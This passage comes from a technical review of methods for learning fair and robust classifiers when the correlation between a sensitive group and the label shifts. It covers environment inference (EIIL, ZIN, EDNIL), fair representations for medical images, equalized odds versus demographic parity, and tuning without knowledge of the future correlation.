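Creager and colleagues conclude that EIIL needs both the inferred split and the penalty. This is true for the reversed test, but the estimates suggest that the two parts contribute very differently. Reweighting by the inferred split raises the average from 56% to 74%. The penalty then improves accuracy on the exceptions and reduces it on typical people by about the same amount, so it might add almost nothing on data where sex and income were unrelated.

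The inferred split was probably far from perfect. If the reference classifier resembled the ERM classifier in the comparison with ARL, only about three-fifths of its training errors were exceptions, and the rest were typical people.

An inferred split worked better than the supplied one on the coloured digits. The dataset comes with two training environments, in which colour agrees with the label for 80% and 90% of images. IRM reached 65.5% test accuracy with those environments, and EIIL reached 68.4% without them. Splitting the images by whether colour and label agree gives a much sharper contrast than the supplied environments do.

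### Waterbirds and online comments

The last stage of EIIL can also use Group DRO, with the inferred environments as its groups. On Waterbirds, this reached 78.7% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 60.3% for ERM and 84.6% for Group DRO with the true groups. EIIL's average accuracy was only 0.4 points below ERM's.

The reference classifier for Waterbirds was a network trained for one pass through the data. Longer training gave worse results, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn simple background features first.

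They also tested EIIL on CivilComments, where a classifier must detect toxic online comments, some of which mention particular identity groups. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for Group DRO, which uses information about which comments mention an identity group. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%.

This result is weak evidence for environment inference, because the reference classifier selected by tuning gave every comment the same prediction. Its errors were all the comments with the other label, so EIIL amounted to Group DRO on toxic and non-toxic comments. The tuning also used worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation data.

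### When the reference classifier ignores the shortcut

EIIL can remove a sound feature if the reference classifier relies on it. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing the share of wrong labels in the coloured digits while keeping colour matched to the recorded label in 85% of training images.

| Wrong labels | Result for EIIL |
|---|---|
| More than 20% | As good as IRM with supplied environments, or better |
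| 10% to 20% | Worse than IRM, better than ERM |
| Less than 10% | Failed, while ERM did well |

When 5% of labels are wrong, for example, shape agrees with the label for 95% of images and predicts it better than colour does. An ERM classifier learns shape and errs mainly on the images with wrong labels. The second stage of EIIL then puts those images in their own environment. Shape agrees with the label for every image in one environment and for none in the other, so the penalty discourages the new classifier from using shape. Colour agrees with the label for about 85% of images in both environments, so the new classifier can rely on colour, but it then fails on test data where the correlation between colour and label is reversed.

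EIIL worked well at every noise level when Creager and colleagues replaced the ERM classifier with a fixed rule based on colour, but writing that rule requires already knowing the shortcut.

Huang and colleagues found a similar problem on Waterbirds. When they chose each method's settings using held-out data that resembled the training data, EIIL correctly classified 68.6% of waterbirds on land, compared with 72.8% for ERM. Training EIIL's reference classifier for 500 steps instead of 100 gave a slightly higher validation score but much worse test performance, so a developer who knows nothing about the coming shift could easily choose the 500-step version.

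### Two explanations for the same data

The dependence on a reference classifier is one case of a general limit. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved that one can't identify the stable features from features and labels alone.

Their example has two features, which can be thought of as a digit's shape and colour. In the combined data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Two different pairs of equally large sources could have produced these data.

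| | Source 1, shape | Source 1, colour | Source 2, shape | Source 2, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% | 80% | 75% | 90% |
| Colour is stable | 80% | 85% | 70% | 85% |

Among images with the same label from the same source, shape and colour are unrelated. Each combination of shape, colour and label is therefore equally common under both histories, and more data wouldn't help tell them apart. Knowing each image's source would, because only one feature's agreement with the label differs between sources. Lin and colleagues proved that every dataset produced by this kind of process has such an alternative explanation.

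They then built the second case as an image dataset in which colour determined the label, apart from noise, and shape was the shortcut. The table gives test accuracy after the correlation between shape and label was reversed.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with the sources known | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes that the feature ERM relies on most is the shortcut. This is true of the usual coloured digits and Adult-Confounded, which were built so that the shortcut has the strongest correlation with the label in the training data. In an ordinary table of records, the data alone can't show whether the assumption holds.

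Lin and colleagues use "stable feature" to mean a direct cause of the label, which raises a further difficulty for fairness. If employers pay women less because they are women, sex is a direct cause of income. A method that recovered the direct causes perfectly would then keep sex, even where fairness forbids its use.

### Extra columns that reveal the environments

Lin and colleagues propose supplying the missing information through an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place at which each record was collected. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a division of the records from that variable alone, and trains the classifier at the same time. It identifies the stable features if two main conditions hold:

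- Once the stable features are known, the auxiliary variable adds no information about the label.
- For every shortcut, some division based on the auxiliary variable changes how well the shortcut predicts the label.

In a census table, the state where someone lives might serve this purpose if the link between sex and income varied between states. But if people with the same education and job earned more in some states, the first condition would fail.

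EIIL can violate the first condition because it can assign any record to any part of the split. It may therefore separate the records by label, and no imperfect predictor is stable across such a split.

In an experiment on house prices, Lin and colleagues trained models on houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on newer ones, with the year of construction as the auxiliary variable. The average squared error was 0.33 for ZIN, 0.48 for ERM and 0.96 for EIIL. EIIL did no better when it was also given the year.

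ZIN performed much better with more auxiliary information on CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling and gender was the shortcut. With one auxiliary attribute, its accuracy in the worst test setting was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven, including whether the person looked young or wore glasses, its accuracy rose to 67.3%. EIIL reached 50.5%, and IRM with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

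EIIL did better at classifying land cover from satellite data, with training locations outside Africa and test locations in Africa. Its accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. ZIN reached 66.1% when it used location but only 62.5% when it used climate. Lin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for the auxiliary variable among the ordinary features. Their method, TIVA, searches for features that are statistically independent of the label and splits the data by them. Anything the label causes should be correlated with it, so an independent feature can't be one of its effects. They proved that such a feature also adds no information about the label once the label's direct causes are known, which is ZIN's first condition.

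This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because TIVA adds assumptions. Independence in the data must correspond exactly to the causal structure, and the data must contain features that are unrelated to the label but related to every shortcut. The first assumption is doubtful for Adult-Confounded, which was built by selecting records by sex and income together. Such selection can create or hide correlations unrelated to the causes of income.

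### EDNIL and later methods

Other methods try to infer environments without a biased reference classifier or an auxiliary variable. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) learns the hidden environments and the invariant classifier together. It looks for clusters of records that differ in how their features predict the label. The original version works only on raw features. A later version, KerHRM, extends it to neural networks but requires a lot of computation.

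EDNIL, the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces the clusters with a network that has several outputs, called heads. Each head learns its own relation between features and labels, and EDNIL assigns each record to the environment of the head that best predicts its label. One penalty discourages environments that merely separate the labels. Another uses feedback from the partly trained invariant classifier to discourage environments between which that classifier's average loss differs.

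Huang and colleagues tested EDNIL on their milder version of Adult-Confounded, with base rates of 90% and 10%. They used a network with one hidden layer instead of two and tuned all the methods on data with the training correlation rather than on the reversed test data. Their figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of Creager and colleagues.

| Method | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
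|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.4% | 66.8% | 40.7% |
| EIIL | 76.2% | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| KerHRM | 82.4% | 75.1% | 67.9% |
| EDNIL | 80.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| EDNIL without the label penalty | 91.8% | 66.7% | 41.3% |
| IRM with ideal environments | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

Even without tuning on the reversed data, EIIL did much better than ERM, but EDNIL beat EIIL by more than seven points on that data and came close to IRM. KerHRM's results on the reversed data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points. The ideal environments for IRM each paired the high earners of one subgroup with the low earners of the subgroup that differed in both race and sex, so finding them required knowing everyone's race, sex and income.

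Without its penalty for splitting the data by label, EDNIL did no better than ERM, which confirms that such a split does not help remove the shortcut.

The advantage was smaller on natural language. In SNLI, a classifier must judge how two sentences are related, but the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer. On examples where that clue was misleading, accuracy was 52.6% for ERM, 51.7% for EIIL, 54.5% for EDNIL and 56.9% for IRM with ideal environments. Since EDNIL also learns only from features and labels, the impossibility result applies to it too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not fit the process their method assumes.

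*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) creates environments by altering the records instead of sorting them. The method learns how often to apply each of a set of transformations, such as rotating an image or changing how strongly colour follows the label. It can be combined with IRM or Group DRO, and it improved worst-case accuracy on standard image benchmarks. However, someone must choose the transformations, and a shortcut that none of them alters will look stable.

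Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that better environments may not be enough. They constructed problems in which two environments contain enough information to identify the stable feature, but finding it quickly would require solving a problem that they assume is computationally hard. An exhaustive search would succeed with a moderate amount of data but take impractically long. These are worst cases, and they don't show that census data pose such a problem.

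Zhou and colleagues also measured how the choice of environments affects the data needed to identify stable features. If the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify them. In one simplified setting, the data needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the shortcut differs between environments. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the data needed, so a few contrasting environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

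## When hiding the group helps after the data change

EIIL and its successors have to infer which feature is the shortcut, whereas the designer of an encoder trained to hide sex has already chosen what to remove. If sex predicts the label in training but not later, hiding it might make the classifier more accurate on the later data. This depends on why the groups differed in the training data and how clearly the features reveal the group. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) studied both factors with medical images.

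### Presentation, prevalence and annotation

Jones and colleagues divide an image into features that the disease produces, $X_Z$, and features that the sensitive attribute produces, $X_A$. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing once the disease features are known:

$$P(Y\mid X_Z)=P(Y\mid X_Z,X_A)$$

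Three differences between groups can break this condition.

| Difference | What varies between groups | Example with chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Doctors diagnose one sex later, when the disease is more advanced |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | A larger share of the men in the dataset have the disease |
| Annotation | How doctors record the disease | Hospitals with different diagnostic habits treat different groups |

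When a subgroup is confounded with the label, the label is usually more common in one group than in another. Suppose a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it. If 50% of the men and 10% of the women in the dataset have the disease, a man with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill, and a woman with it has a 31% chance. A classifier that can recognise sex from the rest of the image will make better predictions on this dataset by using sex as well as the shadow.

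Such a difference isn't always unfair. Some diseases really are more common in one sex, and a doctor would want to use that fact. Jones and colleagues assume that all the differences they study are spurious, and leave medical experts to decide whether that is true in a given case.

### Why hiding the group cannot pay without a shift

Jones and colleagues set two requirements for a fair representation. It is effective if it removes group information that ERM would have kept. It is harmless if it keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label on the test data. They prove that a representation can't be both when the training and test data have the same distribution.

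ERM keeps group information only if it helps predict the training labels, so a fair representation can be effective only if the training data are biased. A representation that hides the group can't use the group features, so it can be harmless only if those features don't improve predictions on the test data, which means the test data must be unbiased. A fair representation can therefore be both effective and harmless only if the training and test distributions differ.

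This argument covers all three differences, unlike Zhao and Gordon's bound, which depends on base rates. But the argument doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small.

The argument assumes that ERM ignores features that don't help. A network trained on too few examples might learn to use sex by accident, and an adversary could then improve the network even without a shift. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters for large networks trained on large datasets. Kumar and colleagues' work on probes gives some reason to take the possibility more seriously, because they proved that a classifier may use gender features even when the task features would suffice.

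The proof also assumes that a representation can't use the group features without revealing the group, which isn't always true. Suppose half of each sex is sick, and a blood marker is high in sick men and healthy women but low in healthy men and sick women. A representation that records only whether the marker is abnormal for the patient's sex has to use sex, but it reveals nothing about sex and keeps everything needed for the diagnosis. If ERM would have stored sex and the marker separately, this representation is both effective and harmless even without a shift.

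There is no such exception when base rates differ between groups and the features fully reveal the group. A harmless representation would allow the best possible forecasts, which average to the base rate within each group. Because the base rates differ, these averages would also differ and reveal information about the group. The conclusion therefore holds for a confounded subgroup that can be identified from the data.

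Biased annotation also changes what "harmless" means. If doctors miss many cases in women and the test labels contain the same errors, a representation counts as harmless when it lets a classifier reproduce those errors. Measured accuracy could therefore fall when diagnosis improves.

### Eleven tests on medical images

Jones and colleagues used five datasets of chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the back of the eye. Some datasets record several sensitive attributes, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. The task was always to classify images as healthy or diseased.

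Subgroup separability is how easily a classifier can tell which group a person belongs to. An earlier paper, *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023), measured it by training networks to predict the group from the image. The table gives the resulting AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age, under 60 or not | Race or skin type |
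|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.64 | 0.81 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 0.72 | 0.80 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin conditions | – | – | 0.89 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

For the experiments on hiding the group, Jones and colleagues made three altered versions of each training set. In each version, they changed the data for half of the diseased patients in one group, such as women or people with darker skin. They blurred those patients' images to imitate a difference in presentation, deleted the patients to imitate a difference in prevalence, and relabelled them as healthy to imitate a difference in annotation. They never altered the test images.

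They compared ERM, an adversary that saw only the representation, and a version that hides the group among people with the same label. They trained each of the three methods on four versions of the training data for eleven pairs, with five repetitions, for a total of 660 runs. Compared with ERM, the adversary that saw only the representation gave these results.

| Training data | Group easy to identify | Group hard to identify |
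|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | About as accurate or slightly worse | Worse |
| Different presentation | More accurate for the disadvantaged group | Worse |
| Different prevalence | Little or no benefit | Worse |
| Different annotation | Little or no benefit | Worse |

The gains were at most a few points, while the largest losses were more than ten points. Across the altered datasets, the adversary's advantage over ERM rose with separability, with a rank correlation of 0.60 for the unaltered group and 0.56 for the disadvantaged one.

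Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is hard to identify, the features that reveal it are more entangled with the features that reveal the disease, so removing one set damages the other. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. All six pairs with an AUC above 0.9 are chest X-rays and none of the other five are, so the type of image or the size of the dataset might explain part of the pattern. Jones and colleagues also used the same adversary weight for all eleven pairs, and a weight that suits a large X-ray dataset may be too high for a small set of eye images.

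The result for prevalence is probably weak because the data change creates only a mild shortcut, which ERM loses little by using. Deleting half of a group's diseased patients halves that group's odds of disease, for example from a base rate of 50% to 33%. In Adult-Confounded, by comparison, men's odds of a high income in training are about 245 times women's.

The version that hides the group within each label showed the same pattern as the ordinary adversary. This is more surprising because, in theory, this version should cope better with different base rates. Its adversary had a weight of 0.05, compared with 1.0 for the ordinary adversary, so it may have had less influence on the encoder.

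### How separability changes the harm from biased labels

The 2023 paper by Jones and colleagues helps to explain why there is little to gain when the group is hard to identify. A classifier's forecast for an image $x$ is an average over the groups the patient might belong to:

$$P(Y\mid x)=\sum_a P(Y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x)$$

Suppose doctors recorded every sick man correctly but recorded 60% of sick women as healthy, and that equal numbers of men and women are sick. If the image reveals sex, a clearly sick man gets a forecast of 100% and a clearly sick woman 40%. With a threshold of 50%, the classifier misses her. If the image doesn't reveal sex, both get 70%, because the forecast averages the men's correct labels with the women's, and the classifier finds both.

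To test this, the researchers relabelled 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy and trained ordinary networks. Accuracy didn't fall significantly for any pair with a separability below 0.9. Above that level, the group with wrong labels tended to lose more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

They then froze each network and retrained its last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on biased labels encoded more group information when the images contained more of it, but networks trained on the original labels showed no significant association. This supports the assumption that ERM keeps group information mainly when it is useful, although eleven pairs are too few to rule out a weak association.

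Being hard to identify protects a group only while the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones. If women made up 90% of the sick patients in the example, the forecast for everyone would be 46%, and the classifier would miss sick men as well. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density in mammograms, found that subgroup size and separability have distinct effects on fairness. According to the study, choosing a decision threshold using biased labels could substantially affect one or all subgroups if the affected subgroup is a large majority or the subgroups are hard to tell apart. Comparing groups would not reveal the problem if every group's results got worse by the same amount.

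### Which independence to require

Training against an adversary that receives only the representation pushes predictions towards independence from the group (demographic parity). Giving the adversary the label as well pushes them towards independence from the group within each label (equalized odds). *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that the right choice depends on whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label.

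They start by defining a classifier as counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a person would stay the same had the sensitive attribute been different and everything that doesn't depend on it been unchanged. Nobody can observe this alternative version of the person, but an invariant classifier must produce a particular pattern in ordinary data.

| How the data arise | Pattern that an invariant classifier must show |
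|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Equalized odds |
| The features cause the label, and a hidden common cause links group and label | Demographic parity |
| The features cause the label, and the records were selected by group and label | Equalized odds |

The last row also requires that, within each group, the features the attribute doesn't affect contain everything relevant to the label.

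An X-ray fits the first row, because pneumonia causes the shadow on the image. Suppose the shadow looks the same in men and women, so it can't be used to predict sex among patients with pneumonia. If most of the pneumonia patients in a dataset are women, the shadow still predicts sex in the dataset as a whole. An adversary would therefore push the model to discard this useful feature, unless the adversary also sees the diagnosis.

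Product reviews fit the second row when the task is to predict how many readers vote a review helpful, since the text influences the votes. Suppose detailed reviews get more votes, and book buyers vote more readily than shoe buyers and write more positive reviews. If detail is equally common in reviews of books and shoes, it is unrelated to sentiment overall. But a detailed review with few votes is probably about shoes and is therefore less likely to be positive. Detail then predicts sentiment among reviews with the same number of votes, so an adversary given the votes would penalise the model for using detail, even though detail helps predict votes.

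Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews. Instead of an adversary, they used a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they match. In one experiment, they added a marker to the words "the" and "a", and the marker was correlated with the review's score. After training, they switched the marker in each review and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed in 1.4% of reviews when the penalty was applied within each label, and in 2.8% at best when it was applied overall. Strong versions of the overall penalty also reduced accuracy. The theory favours the penalty within labels here because the reviewer's opinion causes the text.

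Using the wrong penalty can be worse than using none. In a task to recognise clothing reviews, where the product causes the text, a penalty on overall differences made the model more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives. The same penalty gave the best accuracy on data with a changed correlation when the model had to predict helpful votes.

These patterns are necessary for counterfactual invariance, but *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that satisfying them doesn't limit how far a classifier can be from invariant. Suppose case numbers are random, and a classifier approves men with even numbers and women with odd ones. It satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but changing any person's sex would reverse the decision about them.

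### When only the base rates change

The simplest correlation shift changes only each subgroup's base rate, as the resampling in Adult-Confounded does. Within each subgroup, people with a given label have the same distribution of features as before, so a classifier that satisfied equalized odds still does, while demographic parity generally fails.

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connected this stability to accuracy. Let $R_{m,y}$ and $R_{w,y}$ be the average losses for men and women with label $y$. The overall loss is

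$$R=\sum_{y}P(Y=y)\big[P(m\mid y)\,R_{m,y}+P(w\mid y)\,R_{w,y}\big]$$

If scores are distributed the same way for men and women with the same label, then $R_{m,y}=R_{w,y}$. The two shares in the brackets always add up to 1, so the loss no longer depends on how many of the sick are women. It stays constant as long as the overall share of sick people does.

Makar and D'Amour also proved that the best among classifiers with a constant loss satisfies this strict form of equalized odds. It generally violates demographic parity when group and label are correlated. Requiring equalized odds may reduce accuracy on the training distribution, but if the correlation could change in any direction, requiring it doesn't make the classifier worse than the best one whose performance doesn't depend on the correlation.

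The proofs assume that the label causes the features and that the classifier can isolate the part of the image the disease affects without knowing the patient's sex. Makar and D'Amour consider this plausible for pneumonia but give electrocardiograms as a counterexample, because heart conditions look very different in children and adults. The theory therefore does not cover differences in presentation, the one case where Jones and colleagues found that hiding the group helped.

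Every combination of group and label must also appear in the training data. If a hospital had never recorded pneumonia in a man, a classifier trained on its records could not learn what pneumonia looks like in men, whatever penalty was used.

### Pneumonia with the correlation reversed

Makar and D'Amour tested the theory on 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, all from patients with pneumonia or with no abnormal finding. They sampled the training data so that 30% of patients had pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia were women, and 90% of the healthy patients were men. As a result, about 79% of women and 5% of men had pneumonia, and women's odds were 81 times men's. This is a far stronger shortcut than the halved odds in the later experiment by Jones and colleagues.

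They tested each network on six datasets in which the share of women among the pneumonia patients ranged from 10% to 95%, with a matching change among the healthy. We can see what should happen by considering a classifier with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes.

| | Training correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a positive prediction | 66% | 31% | 13% |
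| Men with a positive prediction | 13% | 31% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The real test compared four networks. An ordinary network had the highest AUC on data like its training data, but its AUC fell quickly as the correlation weakened and reversed. A network with an MMD penalty on overall differences between the sexes came closer to demographic parity by using sex in the opposite direction. It violated demographic parity less than the best method but was less robust.

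In theory, the penalty should apply within each label, but this network still used sex to some extent, probably because the batches were too small. A batch of 64 patients contained on average only two men with pneumonia and four or five healthy women, too few to measure a difference between distributions reliably.

The most robust network used a penalty that does not split the batch. The penalty weights patients by Kamiran and Calders's reweighing formula, which counts each man with pneumonia 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. This makes sex and pneumonia unrelated in the weighted data, so the network can reduce overall differences between the sexes without removing information about the disease. This network had a lower AUC than the ordinary one on the training distribution but a higher AUC on the distributions that differed most from it. It also came closer to equalized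 odds than the network penalised within labels.

If a combination of group and label is very rare, weighting gives a few patients enormous weights and makes the penalty unstable. Makar and D'Amour suggest measuring the within-label penalty on both training and validation data, and switching to the weighted version if the two values differ greatly.

Roh and colleagues, who introduced the term correlation shift, proved that fair training alone can achieve only limited accuracy and fairness when the correlation between group and label changes. They first resample the training data to reflect the expected correlation, then apply an ordinary fairness method as a separate step. This requires some estimate of the future correlation, whereas Makar and D'Amour always aim for a correlation of zero.

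### When more than the base rates change

Real shifts often change people's features as well as how common each label is. In the American census records that Chen and colleagues studied, income labels within a state changed much more over time than any feature did, with a divergence score of 0.1 against less than 0.01. Between states, the features changed more, race most of all. A guarantee that covers only changes in base rates is therefore more credible for the same state's data next year than for another state's data.

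Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, studied two cases where every simple guarantee failed. In the first, they trained a network on 12,024 American skin cases to identify 26 common conditions, with one more category for everything else. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on new American cases, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

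To find out what had changed, they drew a causal diagram of the data and tested each part. To compare the conditions, for example, they weighted the two datasets to have the same mix of ages and sexes, then checked whether the conditions still differed in frequency. To compare the images, they matched the conditions as well. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after the weighting for age and sex, and the images differed even after conditions were also matched. Among women over 65 with one type of growth, for example, a typical American case had three photographs and a typical Colombian case had five. Equalized odds is guaranteed to hold on the new data only if the distribution of features stays the same for each combination of label and group, and here it did not.

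In the second case, a model used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. The researchers trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units in the same hospital. Accuracy varied by about seven points between age groups in both types of unit, but the 45 to 64 age group went from among the worst served in the general units to among the best served in the cardiac ones.

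They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest accuracy difference between age groups | 7 points | 0.8 points | About 7 points | 11.4 points |

The repair worked almost perfectly on the general units, where the researchers made it, but it raised the equalized-odds gap on the cardiac patients from 0.05 to 0.16. The researchers adjusted finished predictions rather than training an adversary, but training an adversary on the general units would have used no more information about the cardiac ones.

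Yang, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024. They studied radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with chest X-rays from six datasets. Models corrected for demographic shortcuts were fair on the original data but often weren't the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. This favours hiding the group, although a tendency across many models doesn't show that an adversary would make a particular model fairer.

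Changing the task can undo fairness, as changing the hospital can. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) took representations trained with one label and tested them on a range of others. Performance fell on tasks only weakly related to the original label. On the Heritage Health data, some classifiers built on supposedly fair representations violated demographic parity more than the unfair baseline did. Madras and colleagues found better transfer on the same data, but they trained their encoder without a label classifier and measured gaps in error rates.

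### LAFTR on new faces

An, Che and colleagues tested LAFTR under several kinds of shift in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022). They first used computer-generated pictures of objects, with shape as the label and colour as the sensitive attribute. When they changed only the correlation between shape and colour, so that red objects were mostly cubes in training and mostly capsules in testing, LAFTR stayed accurate and fair. When they trained on small objects and tested on large ones, it lost both accuracy and fairness.

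They then trained networks to classify gender in face photographs from the UTKFace dataset and tested them on FairFace, another dataset, with race as the sensitive attribute. The gap in the table is the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between racial groups among people with the same gender label.

| Method | Accuracy, UTKFace | Accuracy, FairFace | Gap, UTKFace | Gap, FairFace |
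|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.9% | 74.5% | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 74.4% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| CFAIR with an adversary that compares the collections | 90.9% | 74.6% | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| LAFTR with ordinary self-training | 96.6% | 83.9% | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| LAFTR with balanced self-training | 96.1% | 85.5% | 2.6 | 5.7 |

LAFTR halved the gap on the original collection, but almost none of that improvement survived on the new one.

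The balanced self-training in the last row is An and colleagues' remedy. It needs photographs from the new collection labelled by race, but not by gender. The current network first labels gender in the photographs it is confident about. The program then distorts each of these photographs, for example by changing its colours, and trains the network to give the distorted version the same label. Ordinary self-training mostly uses photographs of groups the network already classifies well, because it is confident about more of them. The balanced version gives more weight to groups with few confident labels.

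Self-training raised accuracy on the new faces by 11 points over LAFTR and cut the gap by about 40%. CFAIR with an adversary that compares the two collections had a slightly smaller gap, but was no more accurate than ERM on the new faces. Self-training depends on distortions that resemble the real difference between the collections. When An and colleagues allowed only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the new faces fell to 77.3%, though the gap stayed small at 4.3 points.

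They also trained a fair income classifier on California census records and applied it to the other states, where it was less fair. Balanced self-training reduced the unfairness in most states. Distortions are harder to design for tabular data than for photographs, because random changes to someone's age or working hours may not resemble any real difference between states.

For their intensive care model, Schrouff and colleagues also considered keeping only the features whose role stays the same in both settings, but under their causal diagram, no features would have been left. They recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, so that developers can test what has changed before choosing a method. If the sample is small, however, failing to find a shift is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

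## Choosing and auditing a model when the future correlation is unknown

Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, but developers can't always do so. They still have to choose the adversary's weight, the size of any penalty and the number of training steps. They usually train a model with each setting and keep the one that does best on held-out validation records from the same source as the training data. Those records share the training correlation between group and label, so models that use group to predict the label score better on them.

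On Adult-Confounded, ERM was 23 points more accurate than EIIL in training but 48 points less accurate on the test records, where the correlation was reversed. If held-out records with the training correlation gave figures similar to those in training, a developer choosing by validation accuracy would pick ERM. Choosing the adversary's weight this way can cause the same problem. If a stronger adversary makes the encoder discard the shortcut, validation accuracy falls, so the developer would choose a weight close to zero, which makes the method nearly identical to ERM.

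More data would not help. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that a model with the lowest possible expected loss on one population can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

Creager and colleagues avoided the problem by using the reversed test records to choose among 20 settings for each method. They call the resulting scores "overly optimistic", because a developer wouldn't have this information about future data. Chance gains from picking the highest of 20 scores are probably no more than a point or two on a test set of this size. The larger benefit comes from seeing in the test records which way the correlation has moved. Creager and colleagues believe the order of the methods is still informative, but this kind of selection can help some methods much more than others.

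### What careful tuning did to invariant learning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) compared 14 training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out one environment at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the study three times, training 58,000 networks in all. They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The table gives average test accuracy for ERM, IRM and domain-adversarial training, which uses a gradient reversal layer to hide the environment.

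| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | Adversarial, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, coloured digits | Adversarial, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.4% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Each training environment in turn | 63.2% | 63.4% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 57.0% | 67.7% |

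IRM beat ERM by ten points on the coloured digits with settings chosen using images from the test environment, and by half a point with settings chosen using ordinary validation images. Creager and colleagues also used test-environment data to choose settings for Adult-Confounded. EIIL's lead over ERM there is probably real, because it was still about 30 points ahead on data with the correlation reversed when Huang and colleagues tuned both methods on data with the training correlation. Huang and colleagues didn't test ARL, so its 30-point gain over ERM has no similar confirmation.

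Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point on average. But in their own results, CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, was 1.8 points ahead when they chose settings by holding out each training environment in turn. They report that no improvement was statistically significant. They add that many of the methods can behave like ERM when a penalty is set to zero, which helps to explain the similar scores.

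The study is weaker evidence about confounded subgroups than its size suggests. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain, only the coloured digits change the relation between image and label, while the other datasets mostly change how the images look. Even the digit results are averaged over three test environments, and the link between colour and label reverses in only one of them. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that accuracy on the reversed environment remained far below the rest after adding a training environment with the usual link, but came close to the others after adding one with the reversed link.

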